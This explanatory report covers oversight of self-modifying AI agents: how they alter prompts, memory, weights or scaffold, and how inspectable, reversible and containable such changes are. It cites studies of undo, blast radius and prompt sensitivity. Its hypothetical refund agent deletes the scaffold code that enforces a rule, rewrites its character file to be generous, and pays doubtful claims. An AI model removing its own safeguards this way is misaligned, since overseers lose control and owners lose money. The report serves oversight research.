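# How hard it is to oversee AI agents that modify their prompts, memories, weights or code

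## The parts of an agent and what counts as self-modification

An AI agent is a language model together with the program, tools and stored information that let it act over many steps. While a chatbot answers questions, an agent built on the same model can look up an order, issue a refund and check that the money arrived. Some agents can also change themselves by rewriting their instructions, keeping notes for later, writing new tools, producing data used to retrain the model, or editing the program that runs it. Researchers call these systems self-evolving or self-improving agents. They create a problem for whoever is responsible for them, because an agent may have changed since it passed its tests.

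The idea of machines that improve themselves is older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it through I. J. Good's 1966 speculation about machines that design better machines, and through EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s. EURISKO kept its own problem-solving rules as editable code and tried out new ones, but it relied heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed bad rules. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey, described the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Practical systems made slow progress because they had to search through low-level code or raw numerical weights. A language model can propose a change as a sentence or a few lines of ordinary code, which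 Ren and colleagues credit for the recent wave of working systems.

### One refund agent, four layers

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The scaffold, which is the program around the model, combines the shop's standing instructions, notes from earlier cases, a list of the tools the model may call, and the customer's message into one text. This text is the context, meaning everything the model reads before it produces its next output. The model responds with a request to look up the order. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. After a few rounds, the model requests a refund, and the scaffold passes the request to the payment system.

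Now suppose a month later the agent no longer asks for a photo when the broken item cost less than $50. Four changes could have caused this.

The agent may have edited a line in its standing instructions, which changes the prompt and therefore every later context. Or it may have saved a note that photos of cheap items are not worth waiting for, which the scaffold now retrieves and adds to the context whenever a similar case comes in. Such notes make up the agent's memory. Many agents also keep a skill library, a store of procedures, often executable code, that the agent wrote or collected and can reuse. A saved program that approves cheap claims would have the same effect as the note.

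The change may also be in the weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to a given context. If a training run used conversations in which the agent skipped the photo and the customer left satisfied, the model will ask for photos less often, even if there is no written instruction or note about them. Or the agent may have deleted the code in the scaffold that held back each refund until a photo arrived.

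The customer cannot tell these apart, but an overseer has to look in a different place for each. The layers also differ in force, since instructions only influence the model, while code in the scaffold can block an action. *How Claude remembers your project* makes this distinction for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It says that instruction files shape what Claude does without guaranteeing it, while the client program enforces permission settings whatever Claude decides. So a refund agent that can edit its instructions can make itself less likely to follow a rule, and one that can edit its scaffold can remove the code that enforces the rule.

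### The agent as a formal state

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, write the whole agent as a tuple of four parts:

θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

The subscript t counts rounds of change, not messages or minutes. The other symbols stand for the following:

- Mₜ is the model's parameters, that is, its weights.
- Cₜ is the stored text that steers the model without altering it: system prompts, lasting memory, worked examples, written procedures and user profiles.
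- Tₜ is the set of tools and skills the agent can run.
- Wₜ is the architecture: the executable workflow that fixes which step follows which, the protocols by which the parts communicate, and the routines and goals that govern the agent's changes to itself.

M corresponds to the weights layer and W to the scaffold. The prompt falls under C. In the memory and skill layer, notes belong to C and executable skills to T.

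A round of self-modification then has the form

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

Here τₜ is the trajectory, the record of what the agent observed and did during the round and how it turned out. The feedback rₜ may be a numerical reward, a written critique or an outcome in the world. The function f is whatever procedure turns the old agent, the trajectory and the feedback into the new agent. For the refund agent, a round might last a week. The trajectory is the week's messages, lookups and refunds, the feedback is the number of complaints, and f is a routine that gives both to the model and prompts it to write one new note. Only the stored text changes, so the new state is (Mₜ, Cₜ₊₁, Tₜ, Wₜ).

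Parts of f can belong to θ. For example, if the refund agent may also edit the routine that requests new notes, this week's change affects how next week's change is made. Lin and colleagues call such a system self-referential.

The equation sets no limit on how much the new agent may differ from the old one. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses a simpler state, a frozen model plus one changeable part that holds prompts, tools and orchestration together. It also defines no distance between modifications, so it doesn't distinguish small edits from large ones. Ren and colleagues' update rule takes all earlier versions of the agent as input, while Lin and colleagues' rule takes only the current one. This difference bears on undoing changes, since in practice an agent can return to an earlier version only if someone kept a copy or can rebuild it.

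### What counts as self-modification

A change counts as self-modification if it persists beyond the task in which it arose, alters the agent's later behaviour, and results from the agent's own activity. Ren and colleagues distinguish two routes by which an agent's activity can change it. The agent can edit its own prompt, memory, tools or control logic directly, or it can produce conversations, scores or examples that an outside training procedure uses to produce new weights. Both routes count because the agent's outputs partly determine the change.

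While handling a case, the refund agent might write itself a note such as "check the delivery date, then the warranty, then pay". The note guides the next few steps and disappears when the case closes. Ren and colleagues place such plans in a short-lived execution state, outside the agent's configuration, so writing one doesn't count as self-modification. It would count if the agent saved the note to a file and read it again next week. Reflexion, a system in which an agent writes a critique of a failed attempt and reads it before trying again, is a borderline case, and Lin and colleagues count it as persistent.

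Long tasks make it even harder to say what counts as self-modification. When a conversation outgrows the context, some agents summarize the older turns and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic studied how Claude keeps and revises notes in *The components of agent memory* (2026). According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), the company's definition of agent memory excludes compaction, learning within a single conversation, and changes to the weights. Excluding compaction is reasonable for a twenty-minute chat, but if an agent works on one task for days, a bad summary on the first morning can misdirect all its later work, even though the summary is discarded at the end.

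The append-only log is harder to classify. Suppose the scaffold saves every refund conversation and the agent never selects or edits anything. If the scaffold never shows the log to the model, the agent has not changed. If it retrieves old conversations into new contexts, a run of angry customers in November can make the agent more generous in December, although nobody aimed at that result. The log then meets all the conditions above. Lin and colleagues exclude it because they require directed optimisation, in which some signal of success steers the changes. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) likewise requires an explicit aim of improving future performance. This requirement is too narrow for oversight, because an overseer has as much reason to watch such a log as to watch a deliberate edit.

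Fine-tuning by human engineers usually does not count as self-modification. When engineers write the training examples, decide when to train and run the training, the change persists and alters the agent's behaviour, but the agent did not produce it. Lin and colleagues give InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, as their example. The distinction is a matter of degree, however. Fine-tuning is closer to self-modification when the training data are the refund agent's own conversations, and closer still when the agent also grades them. An engineer may still start the training, but the agent's outputs supply most of the content of the change.

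Lin and colleagues count a change as self-evolution only if the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step. In *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) Anthropic introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and revises its memory. Developers can let the revisions take effect automatically or review them first. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, dreaming is self-evolution only if the revisions take effect without review, even if the process writes the same memory either way. It makes more sense to treat approval as a control on self-modification than as part of its definition, since a definition that excludes reviewed changes leaves out the proposals an overseer has to judge.

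### Where published classifications differ

Researchers largely agree on what an agent consists of but disagree on how to group its parts. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists model, memory, tools and workflow. Gao and colleagues group prompts and memory together as context because both concern what the model is given to read. Ren and colleagues make one main division, between the weights and a "scaffold" that includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic, so "scaffold" covers far more than the program that runs the model. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) groups tools, skills, memory and context as "assets", separates them from architecture and model, and orders these three categories by how deeply a change to each alters the agent. Papers also use the same symbols for different things. θ is the whole agent for Lin and colleagues but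 only the weights for Ren and colleagues, and W means workflow in one formalism but the toolset in that of Gao and colleagues.

How a stored procedure is classified depends on the scheme. The refund agent might keep its method for partial refunds as a written recipe, as a function that computes the amount, or as a fixed workflow in the scaffold that runs a fraud check before any payment. Lin and colleagues sort these by form, so the recipe belongs to C because it is text, the function to T because it is executable, and the workflow to W because it controls the order of execution. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* similarly distinguishes new tools, which change the available operations, from new architectures, which change how the system organises them. Ren and colleagues treat a skill as a reusable change that an agent may store anywhere, even in its weights.

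Real systems can fit several categories at once. Lin and colleagues classify Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves working programs for reuse, as a tool-creating agent, while Gao and colleagues mark it as changing its prompts, memory, tools and multi-agent architecture. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes a method that ranks and prunes a fixed registry of tools based on experience, without writing notes or new tools. The model then has a different selection of tools to choose from next time.

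Sorting an agent's parts by where they are stored helps an overseer know where to look and what to restore. But it groups text and code together when they are in the same memory store, even though they take effect differently. A note about refunds has an effect only when the model reads and follows it, while a saved function that issues refunds moves money when something runs it.

### What deployed agents change by themselves

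Memory is the clearest example of a layer that commercial agents in 2026 change on their own. In Claude Code, people write the instruction files, though Claude can draft one on request. By default, Claude also writes separate notes on build commands, debugging and the user's preferences, and it decides what to save. Another company, Letta, sells an agent whose memory and capabilities, the company says, evolve with experience.

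Anthropic's hosted service for agents has a feature called dreaming, which launched as a research preview in May 2026. A dream reads a memory store and transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new, reorganised store. It leaves the old store untouched so that developers can compare the two, as Anthropic explains in *Dreams*. The service also logs which agent and session each memory came from, according to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. Dreaming can change agents' behaviour a great deal. The legal AI company Harvey found that its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming in its tests.

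Developers and users still write most standing instructions, but agents also influence them indirectly. Claude Code loads the start of Claude's own notes file into every session, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, so a note near the top works much like a prompt. Anthropic has also let Claude revise instructions directly. In an experiment on company acquisitions that 机器之心 describes, Claude built reference pages from contracts, and the legal brief based on them covered 41 of 57 required facts. Claude then examined the failures and rewrote the instructions for building the pages, so that each contract got its own page with its terms quoted word for word.

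Developers still mainly control the weights and the scaffold. Anthropic lists two ways that Claude Code carries knowledge between sessions, instruction files and notes, and neither retrains the model. Organisations can centrally manage the settings that hold the permissions and sandbox rules, which limit what the agent can access. In 2025 Gao and colleagues called fully autonomous self-evolution an aspiration and not yet the norm. That judgement has quickly become dated for memory, but it still fits the weights and scaffold of the products described here.

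Research systems already modify all four layers. The table lists one system for each layer, placed by its main change, though a system can change more than one. Gao and colleagues, for instance, mark the Darwin Gödel Machine as changing both its prompts and its architecture.

| Layer | Example system | What the agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | Reflexion | It writes a critique of a failed attempt and reads it before the next one. |
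| Memory and skill library | Voyager | It saves working Minecraft programs as skills and calls them again in later tasks. |
| Weights | SEAL | The model writes training material for itself, and a training step on that material updates its weights. |
| Scaffold | Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent rewrites its own program and tests the new versions on coding tasks. |

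## Measuring how hard a change is to oversee

An overseer who knows that the refund agent's new habit comes from a saved note, not its weights, knows where to look. How much work remains depends on three properties of the change. Inspectability is how well an overseer can read the change and predict its effect on behaviour. Reversibility is how fully and easily they can restore the earlier behaviour. Containability is how well they can limit the effects to certain tasks, users, agents and systems.

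A change can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a refund agent writes "skip the photo for cheap items" into a memory store that forty other refund agents also read. Anyone can easily understand and delete the note, but by evening it may have influenced all forty. If the same habit is instead trained into an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed model, nobody can read it there. But if only one trial agent loads the adapter, the habit doesn't spread to the other agents, and detaching the adapter restores the fixed model.

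### Reading a change and predicting its effect

The only change to the refund agent's instructions is a new line, "resolve cheap claims quickly". An overseer who reads it can't tell from the wording alone whether the agent will now skip the photo, skip the fraud check or merely write shorter replies.

Very small edits can have large effects. In one case from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's open model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. It misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, which doesn't change what the code does, the error appeared in 1 of 30. They found such cases with an automated pipeline, in which one model flags odd behaviour in another model's responses,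 edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. Some causes were single lines of standing instructions, much like those an agent might write for itself. One model invented a file name for a tool call because its system prompt included the instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing.

The pipeline searched for surprising cases, so these examples don't show how often a small edit matters. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested agents in simulated public services, rewording their open-ended prompts without changing the meaning. In the education scenario, the model Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original wording, in none with one rewording and in all with another. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but a difference between none and all ten is unlikely to be due to chance.

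Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for looking inside a model did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of prompt edits. They gave Opus a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change a particular behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also query one of the tools, which translate the target model's internal activity into words or labelled features. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them.

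Asking the agent itself gave no special advantage either. The researchers trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and these models became about as accurate as Opus. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The researchers found no evidence that a model has private knowledge of what an edit will do to it.

The dependable way to predict a change's effect is therefore to run the agent with and without it and compare the results. This is affordable for prompt edits, since a complete investigation in the pipeline, with 5 to 15 edits, cost about $1 to $2. But the comparison only covers situations the overseer thought to try, and a self-modifying agent may later encounter others.

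### Returning to an old version and removing one change

Say the refund agent saves its bad note about photos on Monday and twelve useful notes about couriers and warranties over the next four days. The overseer notices the problem on Friday. Whole-state rollback means returning the layer to a saved earlier version, in this case Sunday's copy of the memory, which removes the bad note and the twelve useful ones. Selective removal means deleting Monday's note and keeping the rest. It loses less work, but the overseer has to know which note caused the problem and whether any later note builds on it. If a note from Wednesday reads "treat mugs like kettles", the habit from Monday's note may survive the deletion.

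Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, compared ways of undoing a modification on 300 synthetic tasks. In each task, one modification changed the state of an agent's scaffold, a second, legitimate modification followed, and the system then tried to undo only the first. Restoring a snapshot of the whole state failed all 300 times because it also removed the second modification. Restoring only the parts that the first modification had touched worked in all 300 tasks when the second had changed something else, but in 159 when both had changed the same part, for instance by adding steps to the same processing chain. Undo procedures written by a language model did worse, with 243 and 131 successes. The whole state took up little more than a kilobyte in these tests, so the perfect score may not carry over to a large scaffold, where it is harder to tell what a modification touched.

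Ordinary files behave similarly. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, after which another writer changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file to its original version erased the later work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the later work in all four. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. Delay therefore makes it harder to remove only the agent's edit, since each later change may overlap with it.

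Both kinds of undo depend on what the system recorded beforehand. In an example from Sah and colleagues, a modification sets a timeout to 60 seconds. To reverse it, the system needs a record that the old value was 30, or that no timeout existed, because the modified state contains only the 60. In a separate set of 600 tasks, they had a language model write both a modification and its undo. Of the 478 modifications that improved the agent at its task, 197 had an undo that failed when they tested it from a range of starting states. With a richer set of operations for recording and restoring state, the model repaired 180 of the 197 undos without changing the modifications. Most of these self-edits were therefore reversible in principle, but the agent could not have reversed them with the original operations.

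To undo a wrong memory update, an agent's memory system must both keep the old value and be able to restore it. *MoM* (2026) describes tests in which an agent's memory held an object's location, accepted a wrong update and later received a message that the update was an error. A memory store that kept the old location and could return to it recovered the location every time. With retention switched off, the same store never recovered it. Graphiti, another memory system, kept the old location in every case but never recovered it either, because it had no operation for making an invalidated fact current again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

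### Keeping the effects within bounds

Containability depends first on where the change is loaded. If the refund agent's note is in one customer's record, it can affect only that customer's cases. If it is in a shared store, it can affect every customer, and if other agents copy it into their own memories, deleting the original won't remove the copies.

An undo may also cover less than the change did. Google's toolkit for building agents, the Agent Development Kit, includes a rewind feature that returns a session to an earlier point. According to its documentation at adk.dev, rewinding restores the state of that session but not state that belongs to the user or to the whole application. If the refund agent wrote its note to application-wide state, the note will remain after the overseer rewinds the session.

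Overseers can also limit what a changed agent is able to do. They could restrict where a change is active by loading a new note for only 5% of claims. Or they could set a $50 payment limit in code that the agent can't edit, which restricts the damage no matter what the agent has learned. The payment limit works even on changes that nobody has noticed yet.

### Testing what an undo restores

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, offer a way to put numbers on some of this. They work at Uniphore, a software company whose platform reads records of deployed agents' work and revises the agents automatically. For any change, they define three measures of recoverability:

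- Re-approval, g, is 0 if someone kept the old value, so that undoing the change means simply writing it back. It is 1 if no copy exists, because the system must then generate an undo and get it approved like any new change.
- Restoration fidelity, ρ, is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as they had before the change.
- Blast radius, β, is the share of test tasks whose outcome changes while the modification is in force.

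The value of g depends more on record-keeping than on which layer changes. Keeping a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) gives g = 0, while overwriting a prompt without saving the old version gives g = 1. Wang and Qi let a change go live without a person's approval only if g is 0 and the test it must pass has proved reliable enough.

Both ρ and β compare outcomes task by task, so they can show differences that an average would miss. Suppose the refund agent passes 12 of 20 test tasks. After a change is made and then undone, the agent again passes 12, but it fails three tasks that it used to pass and passes three that it used to fail. The pass rate is the same, but ρ is 14/20, or 0.70, because six tasks have a different outcome.

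Some of those six might have changed anyway, since agents built on language models don't behave identically from run to run. *WatchPoint* (2026) measured this on web-development tasks by comparing the first attempts from two runs of the same coding model under identical conditions. Even with the setting for random variation at zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. To account for such variation, Wang and Qi also run the unchanged agent twice, which they call a null change. The results serve as noise floors for ρ and β, and only differences beyond those floors count as effects of a change or an undo.

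The experiment used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and works with a reservations database. The airline part has 50 tasks, 30 for training and 20 for testing. An automatic routine read the agent's failed training conversations and proposed revisions to its system prompt. A program scored each attempt mainly by checking whether the database ended up in the right state.

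The researchers first restored the saved original prompt. Fidelity was 0.95, equal to the noise floor, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.038 to 0.038. This test mainly checks the method, since the same model given the same prompt should behave the same way.

Next, the researchers hid the original prompt and had the routine write an undo without it, as it would have to if nobody had kept a copy. The routine wrote three, with fidelities of 0.75, 0.83 and 0.90, against a floor of 0.98 for this part of the experiment. Together they fell 0.16 below the floor, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.27, so an approximate undo left the agent measurably different from the original. The undos were close rewrites of one another, so they provide less evidence than three independent ones would. The researchers also measured them on the training tasks but measured the saved copy on the test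 tasks, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. The platform's approval test rejected all three undos, so the results show only what would have happened if one had gone live.

To measure blast radius, the researchers deployed revisions that had passed the approval test, one at a time, on all 50 tasks. Three revisions with complete data changed the outcomes of 12, 14 and 12 tasks, while the null change altered 4. After subtracting the null change's 4 as noise, the revisions changed an average of 17% of outcomes, with an interval of 8% to 27%. Across the three revisions, 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so an overseer who watched only the average pass rate would have seen almost no change.

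Blast radius measures how far a change reaches, so it is a partial measure of containability. A large blast radius isn't bad in itself, since a revision that repaired nine tasks and broke none would also have one. The measure covers only the test tasks, not the other users, agents or systems that a change may affect.

Wang and Qi ran these tests only on prompt edits, not on weight updates or edits to tools and skills. They assign weight updates g = 0 by definition, because their platform keeps the previous adapter. They did not measure how far a weight update reaches while it is in force, or how closely behaviour afterwards returns to what it was before.

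### Comparing layers with one score

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, combines several properties into a single score for each layer, called its governance load. Tallam writes the score as g, but it has nothing to do with Wang and Qi's g, so L stands for load in the formula:

L = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

All four inputs run from 0 to 1. The mutation rate μ is how often the layer changes, and the coupling c is how strongly it affects later behaviour. Reversibility r is how easily changes can be undone, and observability o is close to inspectability. The 0.05 keeps the score from becoming enormous when observability is near zero. A layer is hardest to govern when it changes often, strongly affects later behaviour, and is hard to reverse and observe.

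For memory, Tallam sets μ at 0.70, c at 0.80, r at 0.35 and o at 0.55:

L = 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.61

For weights the inputs are 0.20, 1.00, 0.10 and 0.15:

L = 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90 / 0.20 = 0.90

Weights score as the hardest layer to govern, even though they change much less often than memory. A prompt-layer file in which the agent describes its own character scores just 0.02. It changes constantly, but anyone can read it and restore the old version.

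The weights result depends heavily on the reversibility of 0.10. Tallam lists checkpointing among the usual controls for weights, and an overseer who kept a checkpoint can load it again. If that deserves the 0.95 that the character file gets, the calculation becomes:

L = 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.05

Keeping one file cuts the load for weights by a factor of 18, from well above the load for memory to well below it. A much smaller increase in reversibility, r, would also reverse the order. With the other inputs unchanged, the load for weights is 1 − r, which falls below the load for memory once r exceeds about 0.39. An overseer can also keep old versions of memory, and if memory has the same reversibility of 0.95, the two loads are nearly equal.

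| Layer | μ | c | r | o | Load L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character file | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Memory, old version kept | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Weights, checkpoint kept | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Tallam says the inputs are illustrative and calls the score "a conceptual instrument, not a calibrated benchmark". It works well as a list of questions to ask about a layer. But the 0.95 is an assumption, and the ranking mostly reflects the assumptions put in, especially whether anyone kept a copy, which varies between deployments.

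One problem is that r covers two different operations. Loading a checkpoint is a whole-state rollback, for which 0.95 seems reasonable. Removing one learned habit from the weights while keeping everything learned since is a selective removal, for which Tallam's 0.10 may be more accurate. Observability has a similar problem. The character file gets 1.00 because people can read all of it, but the experiments with reworded prompts show that reading a text may reveal little about its effect. A layer's reversibility can also depend on other layers, as Tallam found when restoring an agent's self-description failed to restore its behaviour.

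Because the formula multiplies by 1 − r, a perfectly reversible layer scores zero even if nobody can see into it. But a saved checkpoint only helps once someone has noticed a bad change. The score also leaves out any effects a change has before someone undoes it. The prompt edits on the airline benchmark were as reversible as a change can be and would score close to zero, but they altered one outcome in six while they were in place.

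### Actions that no undo recalls

Suppose the refund agent's bad note leads it to approve 40 doubtful claims a day, and the overseer deletes the note after a week. Deleting the note restores the agent's memory but does not recover the 280 payments already sent.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate an agent's internal state from the state of the world. By internal state they mean its context, its beliefs and the information it has gathered, all of which a system can roll back by cutting the context off at an earlier point. Self-modification adds stored memories, weights and scaffold code to the internal side, and cutting off the context does not restore those. The state of the world consists of what the agent's actions have changed outside it. Whether that can be put right depends on the action, and Zhai and colleagues distinguish four classes:

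- Idempotent actions, as they use the term, leave the world unchanged. Looking up an order is an example.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as setting a flag on an order and clearing it again.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can produce an acceptable result. A customer can cancel a booked ticket for a fee, or the agent can send a correction after a mistaken email.
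- Irreversible actions allow no acceptable repair, or only one at a prohibitive price. Zhai and colleagues' examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

They argue that better planning by the agent cannot remove the cost of a compensable action once it has happened, or repair an irreversible one. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it means that an overseer who wants to reduce the cost of mistakes has to change the actions available to the agent, for example by holding each refund for a day before paying it.

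An action's class isn't always obvious. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A disclosure never meets the last condition. If the refund agent emails one customer's address to another, it can delete its copy of the message, but the recipient may have already read it.

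The researchers drafted a register of 536 tools that agents can call and labelled 115 of them irreversible. One researcher then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. The ratings matched the register for only 75 tools and were more severe for 67. The disagreements were about questions such as whether an outsider might have seen the effect and who could repair it. An overseer can't answer either question from a tool's name, so even a careful one may misjudge how much of an agent's work can be undone.

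Rolling back the agent can also cause it to repeat an action. According to adk.dev, a rewind in Google's toolkit removes interactions from the model's context but leaves outside systems unchanged. If the agent issued a refund during those interactions, it may issue the refund again. The survey *Always-On Agents* lists such duplicated effects among the most serious recovery failures and recommends linking every outside effect to the internal records that justified it. An overseer who deletes the bad note could then find the 280 payments that relied on it and decide which to pursue, provided the rollback doesn't also erase the list of payments.

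## Changes to prompts and context

The easiest way for an agent to change its own behaviour is to write text that it will read later. This requires no training run or access to its own code, and anyone can read the result. Reflexion showed in 2023 how much an agent could improve this way, and later systems moved from writing notes about one task to writing standing instructions for all tasks.

### How Reflexion retries a task

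Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a loop around a language model whose weights stay fixed. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. The evaluator may be a known answer, a set of tests, a simple rule or another call to a model. If the attempt failed, the model reads the record of it and writes a short critique of what went wrong and what to do next time. The program stores the critique in a small buffer, resets the task and adds the buffer to the context for the next attempt. In symbols:

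sₜ = R(τₜ, rₜ, bₜ)

bₜ₊₁ = the last Ω entries of (bₜ, sₜ)

Here τₜ is the record of attempt t, rₜ is its score, bₜ is the buffer and sₜ is the new critique. R is the model prompted to write critiques, and Ω is the size of the buffer, usually one to three entries. Because R also reads the buffer, an old critique can influence a new one.

One of the paper's examples comes from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it finds both objects on desk 1 and picks up the mug. It then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, twice types the command to use one without effect, and fails the task. In its critique, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, notes that the lamp is on desk 1, and plans to go there first. On the second attempt, it goes to desk 1,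 takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds.

Shinn and colleagues present this as an agent correcting the order of its search, but the agent also took the mug first in the successful attempt, so the order can't have been the problem. The first attempt failed because the agent walked away from the lamp. The agent seems to have succeeded later because it had written down the lamp's location, even though it had also written down a wrong explanation for the failure.

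Reflexion worked well for its time. With critiques, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of retries, while the same agent without critiques stopped improving after about six rounds. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Reflexion solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

The gains depended on a reliable signal of failure. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in a single try and 68% when it wrote its own tests, ran them and then critiqued its failures. When it ran tests but didn't write critiques, it still solved 60%. Writing critiques without running tests lowered the score to 52%, because GPT-4 couldn't tell when its code was already right and made harmful changes to it.

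### From critiques to standing instructions

A Reflexion critique applies to only one task. Later methods rewrite the instructions that an agent reads for every task, so a lesson from one task can change how the agent handles all the others.

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) treat prompt revision as a search through possible prompts. Their program, also called GEPA, keeps a pool of prompts that starts with only the original. In each round it picks a prompt that does best on at least one validation task, so it can build on prompts that excel at only a few tasks as well as on the best all-round prompt. It runs the agent with that prompt on a few training tasks. A language model then reads the prompt, the record of the runs, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, and writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher on the same few tasks,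 GEPA adds it to the pool, records which prompt it came from, and tests it on the whole validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on that set.

GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts, turned a question-answering system's one-sentence instruction for writing a second search query into a long list of advice, including a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. Across six tasks, GEPA scored 6% higher on average than a reinforcement-learning method that changes the weights, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

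A model that repeatedly rewrites one long document can lose most of what it has learned. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this context collapse and describe a case in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites all its notes after each task. After 60 tasks, the notes were 18,282 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. The paper describes only this case in detail, but any method in which a model rewrites all its notes runs the same risk.

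The ACE method stores the context as separate entries and never rewrites the whole text. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. After a task, one call to the model draws lessons from the attempt and another turns them into a few new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email, ACE raised an agent's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. The agent still scored 57.2% when ACE had no access to the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had run. On a task of labelling financial documents, which offers no such signal, updating the context without the answers lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%.

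Agents can also keep their instructions in ordinary files and edit them as they work. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a monitor alerts the agent when its performance stalls or drops. The agent reads the record of the failure and writes itself a new rule, which affects its behaviour while the system is still testing whether to keep it. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, keeps an agent's character in a text file named SOUL.md, which the agent can rewrite. A refund agent with such a file could change "be careful with the shop's money" to "be generous" in a few seconds.

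### Critiques that miss the cause

All these methods assume that a model can tell from a failed attempt what went wrong. The desk-lamp example suggests that it may not be able to, and there is evidence that such mistakes are common.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old Reflexion logs from ALFWorld, in which the agent ran on GPT-3.5. In 16 of the 50 tasks where the agent had needed at least one critique, half or more of the later critiques nearly copied earlier ones. None of the 121 critiques written for these tasks named the task's object. In one case the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its critiques discussed a tomato and a microwave, although the agent saw the correct task at the start of every attempt.

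To see whether the critiques did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, wiping the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first try that had taken it seven and eight attempts with its critiques. It failed to solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so those tasks provide little evidence about harm. The original results are also hard to interpret, because the paper lists how many attempts each of the 16 tasks took to solve but counts none as solved.

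A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its critiques but solved only the same two tasks. The researchers also tried a small program that extracts the failed commands from the log and gives them to the model with the task description. The share of critiques naming the right object rose to 86%, which is unsurprising because the prompt now included it. The agent solved three tasks, one of which also involved a mug and a desk lamp.

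*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test than naming the right object. It uses 1,821 recorded attempts in which AI annotators and human experts had marked the main mistakes. It asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether each attempt contained a failure, at which steps it occurred and what caused it. Both models nearly always detected that something had gone wrong, but each answered all three questions correctly for fewer than 30% of the attempts. Both models date from 2025, so current ones probably do better.

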